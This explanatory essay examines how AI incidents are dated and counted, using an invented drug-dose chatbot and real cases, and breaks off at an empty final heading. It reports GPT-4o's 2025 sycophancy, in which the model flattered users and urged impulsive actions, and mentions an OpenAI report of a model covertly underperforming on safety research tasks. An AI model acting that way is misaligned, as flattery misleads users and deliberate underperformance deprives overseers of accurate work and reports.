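# When an AI failure begins and ends, and how many incidents one model flaw counts as

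## What is an AI incident, and why does a flaw inside a model fit the definition badly?

An AI incident is, roughly, an occasion on which an artificial intelligence system harms someone or something. Several organisations record these incidents, as aviation authorities record accidents, because knowing what went wrong may help others avoid a repeat. One large collection is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which volunteers and researchers maintain under the Responsible AI Collaborative. By 2024 it held more than 750 incidents drawn from over 3,000 published reports (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs another, the AI Incidents Monitor, which draws its cases from news coverage.

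An AIID record has a title, a number and a date. This format suits a collision between a driverless car and a cyclist, but it suits chatbots less well because much of what goes wrong with them comes from flaws. A flaw is a lasting property of the system that produces wrong or harmful behaviour under some conditions. It may be in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), in the standing prompt that the developer places before every conversation, or in the surrounding software. It shows up occasionally, for different people, for as long as the system runs.

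### Incidents, issues and hazards

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. They say "alleged" because the database's editors record public claims and do not rule on them. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, called the definition "eventy", meaning that a risk has to turn into harm before it qualifies. By then the editors had a backlog of reports that did not qualify. One described research in which small changes to a street sign fooled image-recognition software, but nobody had yet exploited the weakness. For such cases the editors created a second category, the "issue", which is an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected".

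The current guide is slightly broader than the short definition. Its first test for inclusion covers "a discrete occurrence or a traceable series of occurrences". A general risk or trend still doesn't qualify, and an editor must be able to say what happened, to whom and in what setting.

The OECD's definition is wider. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, describe an incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, property, communities or the environment, or it may be a disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of human rights or certain legal protections. In discussing serious incidents, they explain that "series of events" is meant to allow for small incidents that accumulate into a serious one. Perset, Aranda and Rispal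 (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, use the same definition in a scheme that governments can adopt. Neither document gives a rule for deciding which events belong to one series.

The OECD calls something a hazard when it has not caused harm but plausibly could. Perset and Aranda add that hazards include elements of a system's design, training and operating context, so a flaw that has hurt nobody is fairly clearly a hazard in their scheme. In the AIID it would be an issue. The two schemes classify near misses differently. The OECD counts them as hazards, while the AIID counts them as incidents if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, the AIID would class it as a near-harm event if a worker cut the power to a robot that was moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detected the movement and shut itself down.

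Other definitions fit a lasting flaw even less well. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. It quotes the definition used by the AIAAIC Repository, a third public collection, which requires a "sudden" event. A flaw that has been in a model since its release is hard to call sudden, although its discovery may be. The paper also finds that the European Union's AI Act and the California and New York laws on advanced models define narrower terms, such as "serious incident", but not "incident" itself.

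### The drug-dose example

Suppose a developer releases a chatbot on 1 March. Across conversations on all subjects, it states a dangerous dose of one drug in 1 of every 200,000. The chatbot holds 2 million conversations a day, so it gives 10 such answers a day on average. One in 50 of these answers injures someone. The developer first hears of the problem on 20 April. On 1 May it changes the standing prompt, which cuts the rate of dangerous answers by 90%, and on 1 July it withdraws the model.

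| Period | Days | Wrong answers a day | Expected wrong answers | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March to 19 April, developer unaware | 50 | 10 | 500 | 10.0 |
| 20 to 30 April, developer aware, no change yet | 11 | 10 | 110 | 2.2 |
| 1 May to 30 June, new prompt in place | 61 | 1 | 61 | 1.2 |
| Total | 122 | | 671 | 13.4 |

This invented case uses standard arithmetic. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, likewise uses test results to estimate the probability that one answer fails, then multiplies it by the number of answers to get the expected failures in use. The totals are averages. If conversations fail independently, the number of injuries would typically be within about four of 13, so a real developer might see ten or seventeen. Broadwater warns that independence is an approximation, since server conditions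 can affect many answers at once, and the true spread may then be wider.

Under the AIID's guide, most of the 671 wrong answers would not count as incidents. Atherton and McGregor say an incorrect chatbot answer that nobody relies on is usually an issue or a product error. Some of the harmless answers might qualify as near harm, for instance if a pharmacist notices the wrong dose before the patient takes it. The guide gives the similar case of a bank employee who stops a victim from paying a scammer. The 13 or so injuries clearly involve harm, but the OECD's definition can be read as counting them either as separate events or as a single series of events with one cause.

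### Fault, error and failure

Reliability engineers have long distinguished a lasting defect from the occasions when it shows. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary, which has three linked terms.

A fault is the cause of an error, which is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure is an event in which the service that a system delivers departs from correct service. A fault is dormant until some input, which Avižienis and colleagues call the activation pattern, makes it active and produces an error. The error may then spread between components until it reaches the users, or it may vanish first, for example because the program overwrites the faulty value before using it. Most internal faults, they write, cycle between dormant and active. Electropedia, the online vocabulary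 of the International Electrotechnical Commission, uses the simpler word "trigger" to describe the same cycle, in which an active fault may become dormant again once its trigger is gone.

These terms can describe the chatbot. The fault is whatever in the weights makes the model tend to give the wrong dose, and it lies dormant while users ask about recipes or train times. A question about the drug is the trigger. The error occurs when the model's internal calculations give the wrong number a real chance of selection and the model selects it. A filter that checks doses could still stop the reply before it appears. If the reply reaches the user's screen, the service has failed, and the flaw has had one manifestation, which is a single occasion on which it produces a wrong output or action. If a patient then takes that dose and falls ill, the failure has led to a harm event.

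The chain therefore includes the flaw, but at the opposite end from the harm that the incident definitions are based on. A flaw is latent if it has not yet had a visible effect or if nobody has noticed it. For the developer, the example's flaw is latent in the second sense until at least 20 April, though about 500 users have seen it by then.

### Where a language model fits the chain loosely

A fault in ordinary software can often be traced to a particular line of code, but a flaw in a model's weights seldom has such a definite location. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an earlier claim that a few neurons, the small computing units in a model, predict and partly control hallucination (the production of unsupported statements). The study used two small models, including Gemma 3 4B. For each of three sets of questions, the search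 method chose between four and ten of Gemma's 348,160 candidate neurons, and these did predict hallucination. On biomedical questions, they ranked a hallucinated answer above a faithful one about 97% of the time. But 19 of 22 chosen neurons correlated strongly with neurons the method had not chosen, and repeating the search on resampled data gave sets that only partly overlapped. Switching the chosen neurons off changed Gemma's accuracy on trivia questions by about 2.4 percentage points.

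The experiment concerns hallucination in general, so it cannot show where a model stores one wrong dose, but it is evidence against the idea of a single broken part. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), which deals with methods for rewriting individual facts in a model, makes the more moderate claim that models store facts in a "distributed but partially localizable" form. It also reports that with MEMIT, one such method, unrelated behaviour drifts measurably as successive edits accumulate.

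A rare wrong answer also may not reveal a fault at all. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) points out that a wrong classification does not necessarily indicate a bug, because statistical models cannot guarantee full accuracy. A developer could therefore argue that one bad dose in 200,000 conversations is the model's ordinary error rate. Avižienis and colleagues partly answer this argument by judging failure against the function a system is meant to perform, even where the written specification does not cover the case. They accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable" and may be noticed only through their consequences. A chatbot that answers medical questions has clearly failed in its function when it recommends a dangerous dose. Whether the model as a whole is unacceptable is a separate judgement. They use the term "dependability failure" for when a system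 fails more often, or more severely, than is acceptable.

The trigger is the part of the definition that fits a model flaw worst. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish solid faults, which a tester can set off at will, from elusive ones, which depend on rare combinations of inputs and internal state. A chatbot adds chance, because it normally draws each next piece of text at random from a list of weighted possibilities. The same question can therefore bring the right dose many times and then the wrong one. To account for this, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query an "elicitation probability", the chance that a reply shows the behaviour in question. They found that many queries have a small but nonzero probability.

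The rate in the drug example could thus come from different flaws. The drug may come up in 1 conversation in 2,000, with the model getting the dose wrong in 1 of every 100 of those. Or 1 conversation in 200,000 may contain an unusual phrasing that brings out the wrong dose every time. Either flaw would produce 10 wrong answers a day. An investigator who has the user's exact words can reproduce the failure at once if the phrasing causes it. With the first flaw, the same words will give a correct answer 99 times out of 100, so the complaint may look mistaken.

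Real failures can be rarer still for a given prompt. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write a security check safely, then repeatedly gave it the same coding prompt. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failures, which was too few to measure the failure rate. Measuring the rates before and after training directly took a few hundred thousand attempts in total. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) shows a similar effect for a model that fails much more often. Its estimated failure rate was near zero with few samples and settled only after a moderate number of repeats. For the hypothetical chatbot, a trial of 1,000 typical conversations before release would have a 99.5% chance of producing no failures.

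A flaw inside a model also fits awkwardly with how the 2004 vocabulary treats time. In that vocabulary, a failure is a transition from correct to incorrect service, an outage is the period of incorrect service that follows, and restoration ends it. This describes a crashed server well, but on 2 March about ten of the chatbot's users read a dangerous dose while nearly 2 million other conversations go as they should. Avižienis and colleagues partly provide for this with the term "inconsistent failures", which covers cases where some users receive correct service and others do not, but they do not say how to count the outages. There might be ten that day, each lasting one reply, or a single outage from March to July that almost nobody notices.

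### The open question

Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems: "When does a single AI incident begin and end", and does a recurring failure count as one incident or many? They add that it is also difficult to know how to count harm from one model when it spreads over many people or many separate deployments.

The AIID's editors had met both problems in practice. Paeth and colleagues describe "temporal ambiguities", as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where an algorithm contributed to families being falsely accused of fraud and neither the start nor the end of the harm is clear. They also describe "multiplicity", where a chatbot has millions of users and even a small probability of hallucination can affect thousands of them. The drug-dose chatbot counts as 1 incident if the unit is the flaw, about 13 if it is the injury, and 671 if it is the wrong answer.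 The start could be 1 March, when the model went into service, the day of the first injury, which would come about five days later on average, or 20 April, when the developer heard about the problem.

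## When does the failure begin?

The drug-dose failure could be dated from at least six moments: when the flaw enters the model, when the developer releases the model, when a user gets the first wrong answer, when a patient is harmed, when someone notices the problem, or when the developer finds out. In the example, these run from some time before 1 March to 20 April. The choice determines how long the failure appears to have lasted and how much of the harm falls within that period.

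### Six candidate dates

The flaw in the example is in the model's weights, so it arose during training, before 1 March. The developer probably couldn't name the day, because training changes the weights in very many small steps and a tendency can build up over many of them. OpenAI described such a case in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), where a gap in the quality of one model's work grew during training and the company did not find the exact cause. A flaw in the standing prompt is easier to date, because it enters when somebody saves an edit.

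The date the flaw entered the model helps engineers find its cause and identify other models that may have inherited it. But that date is a poor starting point for the failure, because nobody outside the company can get a wrong answer before the release.

The release date is usually the easiest to establish, and in the example it is 1 March. Exposure begins that day, so a developer that wants to warn everyone who may have received a dangerous dose has to go back to that date, even though nothing may have gone wrong by then. If a later software update introduces the flaw, the equivalent date is the day the update goes live.

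The first wrong answer is the first failure in the engineering sense. It comes 2.4 hours after release on average, but probably nobody recognises it at the time, because the user doesn't know the right dose and the developer has no reason to look. Somebody would have to find the answer later in the logs or estimate when it occurred.

The first injury occurs on average about five days after release, around 6 March. This date matters most for the databases because most definitions of an incident depend on harm. It can be hard to determine, since a patient who takes too much of a drug may fall ill days later and may never mention the chatbot to a doctor.

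Somebody first notices a problem on a day between the first wrong answer and 20 April. It might be the day a pharmacist queries a dose, corrects it and tells nobody else. The time from the first wrong answer to that day roughly measures how easy the flaw is to spot. Automated monitoring does not always remove this delay. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Yan and colleagues of cloud services for generative AI, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

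The developer becomes aware on 20 April. This is the fairest date for judging how quickly it responded. It changed the prompt 11 days later, and about two injuries would be expected in that time. But about ten of the 13 expected injuries came earlier, and a record that began on 20 April would leave them out. The date of awareness can also be unclear. If a support agent read a complaint on 3 April and the safety team saw it on 20 April, the company could be said to have known on either date.

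### Why the first wrong answer depends on traffic

Suppose a second developer releases the same chatbot with the same flaw, but has only 2,000 conversations a day. The chance of a wrong answer in any one conversation is still 1 in 200,000. If conversations fail independently, the average wait for the first wrong answer, in days, is 200,000 divided by the number of conversations a day. That is 2.4 hours for the first developer and 100 days for the second, which would put the second developer's first wrong answer around 9 June.

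| Conversations a day | Average wait for the first wrong answer | Average wait for the first injury |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000,000 | 2.4 hours | 5 days |
| 20,000 | 10 days | 500 days |
| 2,000 | 100 days | 5,000 days (nearly 14 years) |

The waits in the table are averages, and they assume that nobody changes or withdraws the chatbot. There is an even chance that the first wrong answer comes within about 70% of the average wait, and a 1 in 20 chance that it takes at least three times the average. For the large developer, the first wrong answer would still come on the first day, but for the small one it could take 10 weeks or 10 months.

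The small developer might never see the flaw. If it changed the prompt and withdrew the model on the same dates as the large developer, the expected number of wrong answers over the whole period would be 0.67, and the chance of none would be about 51%. If a failure starts at the first wrong answer, roughly half of such developers would have had no failure, even though the same flaw was in service for the same 122 days.

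This makes the first wrong answer a bad measure of when a model went wrong, or of which of two models is safer, but it is still a sensible start for the period in which users received bad service. The release date is the same for both developers, so it allows a fair comparison of how long each left the flaw in service. However, the small developer's model may have given no wrong answers for some time after that date.

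### What the rules ask for

The most explicit rule comes from finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to report major failures of their computer systems. Article 3 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which fills in DORA's details, requires firms to measure an incident's duration from when it occurs until it is resolved. If they cannot determine when it occurred, they count from detection. If they learn that it began before they detected it, they count from when it appears in network logs, system logs or other data. If they cannot verify those records, they estimate.

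Falling back on logs to date the start of a failure may affect whether a firm has to report it. Suppose a bank's chatbot starts quoting a wrong fee, and staff notice ten days later at 9 a.m. and correct it by 5 p.m. that day. The incident lasted eight hours if counted from detection, but more than ten days if counted from the first wrong fee in the logs. A duration above 24 hours is one of the thresholds that help decide whether an incident is "major" and therefore reportable.

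Article 3 does not define when an incident "occurs". For a lasting flaw, that could be at release or at the first wrong answer. The article's reference to logs favours the first wrong answer, since logs record what the system did, not what it was liable to do. The article also measures service downtime separately, starting when the service becomes fully or partly unavailable. A chatbot that promptly gives a wrong figure is arguably available throughout, so the incident would have a long duration but no downtime.

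The AIID has to date incidents from public sources, usually without access to anyone's logs. In the October 2026 edition of their guide, Atherton and McGregor rank the dates that an editor may use:

1. the date of the harmful event
2. the date on which harm first occurred, if the episode was an ongoing one
3. the earliest identifiable event in a bounded series
4. the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation
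5. the first public report of harm
6. the publication date of the main source

The last three are fallbacks for when the underlying date cannot be established. The guide tells editors to explain in their notes why they chose the fourth kind. Neither training nor release is on the list.

If one AIID record covered the whole drug-dose episode, it would be dated to the earliest documented injury. On average the first injury happens around 6 March, but the first one reported in a newspaper might have happened on 2 April. If the only source were a lawsuit that didn't say when the injury happened, the record could carry the filing date, perhaps months after the developer had withdrawn the model. Researchers who use AIID dates to study how soon models fail after release need to check which kind of date each record has.

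Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign an EU code of practice. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories commit to reporting "the start and end dates of the serious incident", or best approximations if the precise dates are unclear. The code's glossary does not define the start. Signatories must also describe the chain of events that led to the incident and analyse its root cause, so a report could give 6 March as the start and still explain that the flaw had been in the deployed model since 1 March.

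The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft form for a different group of systems, separates the dates further, with fields for the period of the incident, the date and time of detection, and the date the manufacturer became aware that it had to report. This is better than a single date because a reader can see how long the failure went undetected. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission's reporting scheme does not formally define the start, end or detection of an incident. They also mention that reporters could mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. That would suit the chatbot, because its release date is certain but the date of the first injury may be a guess.

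### Reporting deadlines use a different clock

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents count their deadlines from when the company learns of the incident. The AI Act's *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring, to report a serious incident as soon as they have established a causal link between it and the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. They must report no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. This limit falls to 10 days if someone has died, and to 2 days for a widespread infringement of people's rights or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

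Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains how a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed obligations on high-risk AI. The Article 73 duty may therefore start later for some providers.

Suppose the Act treated the drug-dose chatbot as high-risk, and the developer learned on 20 April that a patient had been injured. Its report would be due by 5 May, 65 days after the chatbot's release, or by 30 April if the patient had died. A 15-day deadline counted from release would have expired on 16 March, five weeks before the developer learned of the injury, so legislators can hardly count reporting deadlines from the failure's onset.

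The rules differ on who must be aware of what before the reporting period starts. Under the code of practice, it starts when a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. If the developer read about an overdose on 10 April but learned only on 20 April that the patient had followed its chatbot's advice, the period would start on 20 April. Under Article 73, the period starts, where applicable, when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If a clinic that used the chatbot learned of the injury on 30 March, the period might start three weeks before the developer learned that its chatbot was involved. The code's limits are also 2, 10 and 15 days for disrupted infrastructure, deaths and other serious harm, with an extra limit of 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches.

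California's SB 53 gives developers of advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, also counted from when the developer knows of the incident. Neither law would probably apply to the drug-dose chatbot. Sidhu and colleagues report that New York has adopted California's definition, which covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and certain ways a model might deceive its developer.

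A developer can meet every one of these deadlines even if a failure went unnoticed for months. Because the deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of a failure, it also has some reason not to look too hard. To try to limit this, signatories of the code of practice agree to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and other companies to report problems to them.

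### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

Ordinary outages are fairly easy to date. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 4 March 2026, one of its internal scheduling systems ran a large batch of queued actions at once and reduced the capacity available to its models. Errors rose at about 4:26 p.m., and the disruption lasted about 30 minutes.

The problems Anthropic had with its Claude models in August and September 2025 were much harder to date. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes a decline in the quality of Claude's answers to three separate bugs in the software and hardware that run the models. The bugs overlapped in time, and each had different symptoms.

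The first was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers configured for a coming version that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more requests to the wrong servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. A user's follow-up messages also tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

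The routing error lasted 30 days, until the fix on 4 September, but negative reports did not spike until 29 August. Recording the spike as the start would make the error appear to have lasted only six days. It would also make the load-balancing change look like the cause, when that change had spread an existing error.

The second bug has the clearest start date. On 25 August, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips began giving high probabilities to pieces of text that should rarely appear, and some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. The flaw was introduced and went live on the same day, and users could see the symptom, but Anthropic did not identify the bug and roll back the change until 2 September.

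The third had a longer history. To choose each next piece of text, Claude's software first finds the most probable candidates, and on TPUs it used a fast approximate method to do so. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results and lose the most probable candidate. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for what looked like a narrower problem, in which the most probable candidate occasionally disappeared at one setting. Without their knowing, the workaround also hid the compiler bug. On 26 August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The compiler bug then began to affect answers from Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably some from other models.

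The compiler flaw was apparently present by December 2024, but the workaround hid its effects for about eight months. For someone repairing the compiler, the relevant start is the date the bug entered it, which the postmortem does not give. For Haiku's users, the failure began in late August. The exact day is slightly uncertain because the postmortem dates the harmful update to 25 August in one place and the removal of the workaround to 26 August in another. The bug was also what Avižienis and colleagues call elusive, because the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and the behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools.

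The date of the first public notice is another possible start. *Model output quality* (2025), on Anthropic's public status page, dates the routing error from 5 August to 4 September and a second bug from 26 August to 5 September. But its earliest entry was posted on 9 September and mentions that the company had opened an investigation the week before. A database that had only that entry's date would place the start of both bugs after their fixes.

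The company noticed the decline late for several reasons. Its evaluations missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which the bugs appeared. The three bugs also affected different platforms at different rates, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

### A similar case in 2026

Much the same thing happened the next spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the products around the model. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to shorten long waits. On 26 March it released an update meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug kept deleting it on every turn after that. On 16 April it added a system prompt instruction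 to keep answers short, and this made coding worse in combination with other prompt changes.

All three have exact dates because each began with a recorded change to the product. Anthropic still took weeks to work out what had happened, because early complaints were hard to tell apart from normal variation in user feedback and two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug hard to reproduce. The dates do not settle whether the first change was a failure. Anthropic chose the lower setting deliberately, knew from its tests that it made answers slightly worse, and told users about it. It reversed the decision on 7 April, calling it "the wrong tradeoff". If the lower setting was a failure, it began on 4 March, even though the product was then working as Anthropic intended.

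Anthropic now plans a trial period and a more gradual release for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence. This should help to date and limit flaws that appear often, but it would help less with one as rare as the drug-dose flaw. A week's trial on 1% of traffic, or 20,000 conversations a day, would have only about an even chance of producing even one wrong dose, and somebody would still have to recognise it.

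## When is the failure over?

The failure might have ended on 1 May, when the developer of the drug-dose chatbot changed the standing prompt, or on 1 July, when it withdrew the model. Under DORA, the EU rule for financial firms, an incident lasts until the firm resolves it. By that measure the failure lasted 61 days if the prompt change resolved it and 122 if only the withdrawal did. After either date, the next model may still give wrong doses, and the injured patients may not have recovered.

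### Five possible ends

| Possible end | What has to be true | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | The behaviour has stopped, or has become rare enough to tolerate while work continues | 1 May, in part |
| Removal | The system that people use no longer has the flaw | 1 July |
| Verification | Somebody has good evidence that the removal worked | Unknown |
| Full correction | No copy or version still in use has the flaw | Unknown |
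| Repair | The people harmed have recovered or received compensation, as far as either is possible | Unknown |

Whether the failure was contained on 1 May depends on how many injuries the developer is willing to tolerate. The new prompt cut expected injuries from about six a month to 0.6. A developer that had set its limit at one a month would call the failure contained, even though the remaining wrong answers would injure about one more person before the withdrawal.

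The withdrawal took the model out of service but did not repair the flaw. The company presumably still has the weights, and the flaw could return if engineers built another model from them.

Withdrawing the old model also doesn't verify that the failure is over. The replacement may well have the same flaw if both models learned from the same documents. Ruling out a failure this rare takes a very large number of test conversations, so the developer might find out in August whether the replacement has the flaw, or it might never find out.

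Full correction depends on other companies. Some may have built products on the model and have contracts that let them keep the old version for months. Others may have trained smaller models on its answers, and those models may give the same wrong dose.

Harm can also start after the model is withdrawn. A user who saved a reply in June might follow it in September and be injured two months after the model's last answer. Some injuries may be permanent, and then the only available repair date is the date of a settlement or court judgment.

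The AIID avoids choosing between these ends. Atherton and McGregor's list of the fields that editors fill in for an incident includes one date and no field for an end date. Editors can add later developments in an optional note or attach an "incident response", which Atherton and McGregor define as a concrete action taken because of the incident, for example to contain it, correct it or compensate someone. A response does not change the boundaries of the original incident. Recording a single date is reasonable for a database that works from news reports, but it means that nobody can calculate durations from the incident dates alone.

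### Why a fix is often partial

Changing the standing prompt does not change the model's weights. An instruction to refer all questions about doses to a pharmacist might work in most conversations and fail in the rest, perhaps because a conversation is very long or in a language the developer did not test. The remaining failures then cluster in the situations the fix missed, so a developer that retests only with the wording of the original complaint will probably find nothing wrong.

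Filters have a similar limit. A filter that looks for doses in milligrams may miss a dose the model gives in tablets. It also protects only the products that include it, and somebody may later remove it because it slows replies or no longer seems necessary. Anthropic's engineers did something close to this in August 2025, when they removed the workaround that had been hiding the compiler bug.

A developer can retrain the model on corrected examples until the right answer becomes much more likely. This changes the weights and may remove the flaw. Later training changes the same weights and can undo some of the correction, whether the developer is adding a skill or a customer is adapting the model to its business. If the wrong answer came from a document in the training data, the next model may learn it too unless someone removes the document.

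Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot delete those copies. It can publish a corrected version and ask users to switch, but it usually doesn't know how many still run the old one. The failure may therefore never be fully corrected. The developer can give the date it stopped distributing the flawed version, but people may still be using that version after that date.

### The GPT-4o rollback

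In April 2025 OpenAI contained and removed a flaw within about two days of recognising it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic, or too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took around 24 hours, so the updated model was out of service by about 29 April.

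No one had shown that the restored version was free of sycophancy. OpenAI called its behaviour "more balanced" and said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, that it was still testing new fixes. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. The rollback therefore returned users to whatever level of sycophancy the earlier version had.

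OpenAI also had no standard test to verify the result. None of its pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy, and its general tests and small user trials had mostly favoured the faulty update. Passing the same tests again would have been weak evidence that the restored model was less sycophantic. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

The cause was only partly known. On 2 May OpenAI gave an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to produce the behaviour. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. A rollback removes all the changes at once, so it does not show which ones caused the behaviour, and a later update could bring back the same combination.

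Repair is the hardest of the five endpoints to assess in this case. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and some of them may have acted on what the model told them during those five days. Neither of OpenAI's statements describes any attempt to find those who did.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, could name a cause and the date it was fixed, but its cars kept breaking the law. In Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus but then drove on too early.

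Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. It said its software had long included features to stop its cars from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. These features didn't cause this problem until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a school bus might calculate that it was in the way and move off. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on 22 September.

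Waymo gradually updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, then recalled them in December. A recall covers every vehicle with the defect, so for the purposes of the recall, the failure ended on 17 November, when the last vehicles were updated.

Those 12 days led to a dispute. On 5 November Waymo assured Austin's school district that software updates were in place. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter the district sent on 20 November, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo's assurance, and the district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". But FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November. So all five happened before the last cars had the update,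 and are weak evidence that it didn't work.

The violations that followed are better evidence. By mid-January the district had counted 24 in total, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Two or three of these came after Waymo spent four hours in early December testing two cars with seven of the district's buses. The Texas Tribune (2026) puts the total at 25 tickets by early March. The average in Austin therefore fell from about 1.5 violations a week before the fix to about 0.4 a week afterwards, including school holidays. A partial fix would produce roughly this pattern, although how much Waymo's cars drove near school buses may also have changed.

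The latest finding looks worse for Waymo because "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after 17 November 2025. This led NHTSA to open a query into the recall on 6 November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and is examining whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

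A majority of incidents after the fix does not by itself prove that the fix failed, because the regulator may have been counting for most of a year after the update, compared with about three months between the start of the school year and the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. The article also quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

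### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The algorithm in the Dutch childcare scandal treated a second nationality as a sign of risk, and the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Dutch families*, gives a single date, 1 September 2018, but families had been in trouble for years by then. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes a mother who received a letter from the tax authority in 2012, and Vice's *How a Discriminatory Algorithm Wrongly Accused Thousands of Families of Fraud* (2021) traces the wrongful accusations back to 2013. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the scandal became public in 2018, so the database's date seems closer to the publicity than to the harm.

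Paeth and colleagues suggest that the failure could have started when the algorithm was introduced, but it is unclear when that was. They found the end just as difficult to determine, because the accusations left families with severe debts and led to many children going into foster care, harms that switching off the algorithm does not reverse.

The Dutch government's compensation of parents gives some idea of how long repair can take. A February 2026 government letter to the Dutch parliament reports that officials had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications by the end of 2025. Parents recognised as victims received at least €30,000, and €40,400 on average. Some were still waiting for compensation for additional losses. Officials also had 8,703 objections to deal with at the end of 2025, according to a copy of the government's answers to parliament on berthub.eu. The version published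 by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, says that the government is doing everything it can to complete parents' financial recovery by the end of 2027, which would be 15 years after the 2012 letter.

Part of the difficulty comes from treating the scandal as one incident. Paeth and colleagues mention the alternative of recording each family's case as a separate incident. Each case might well have usable dates, from the first letter to the final payment, but the database would need thousands of nearly identical records. The final payment would also be a poor end date for a family whose children had spent years in care.

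### Is a repeat the old failure or a new one?

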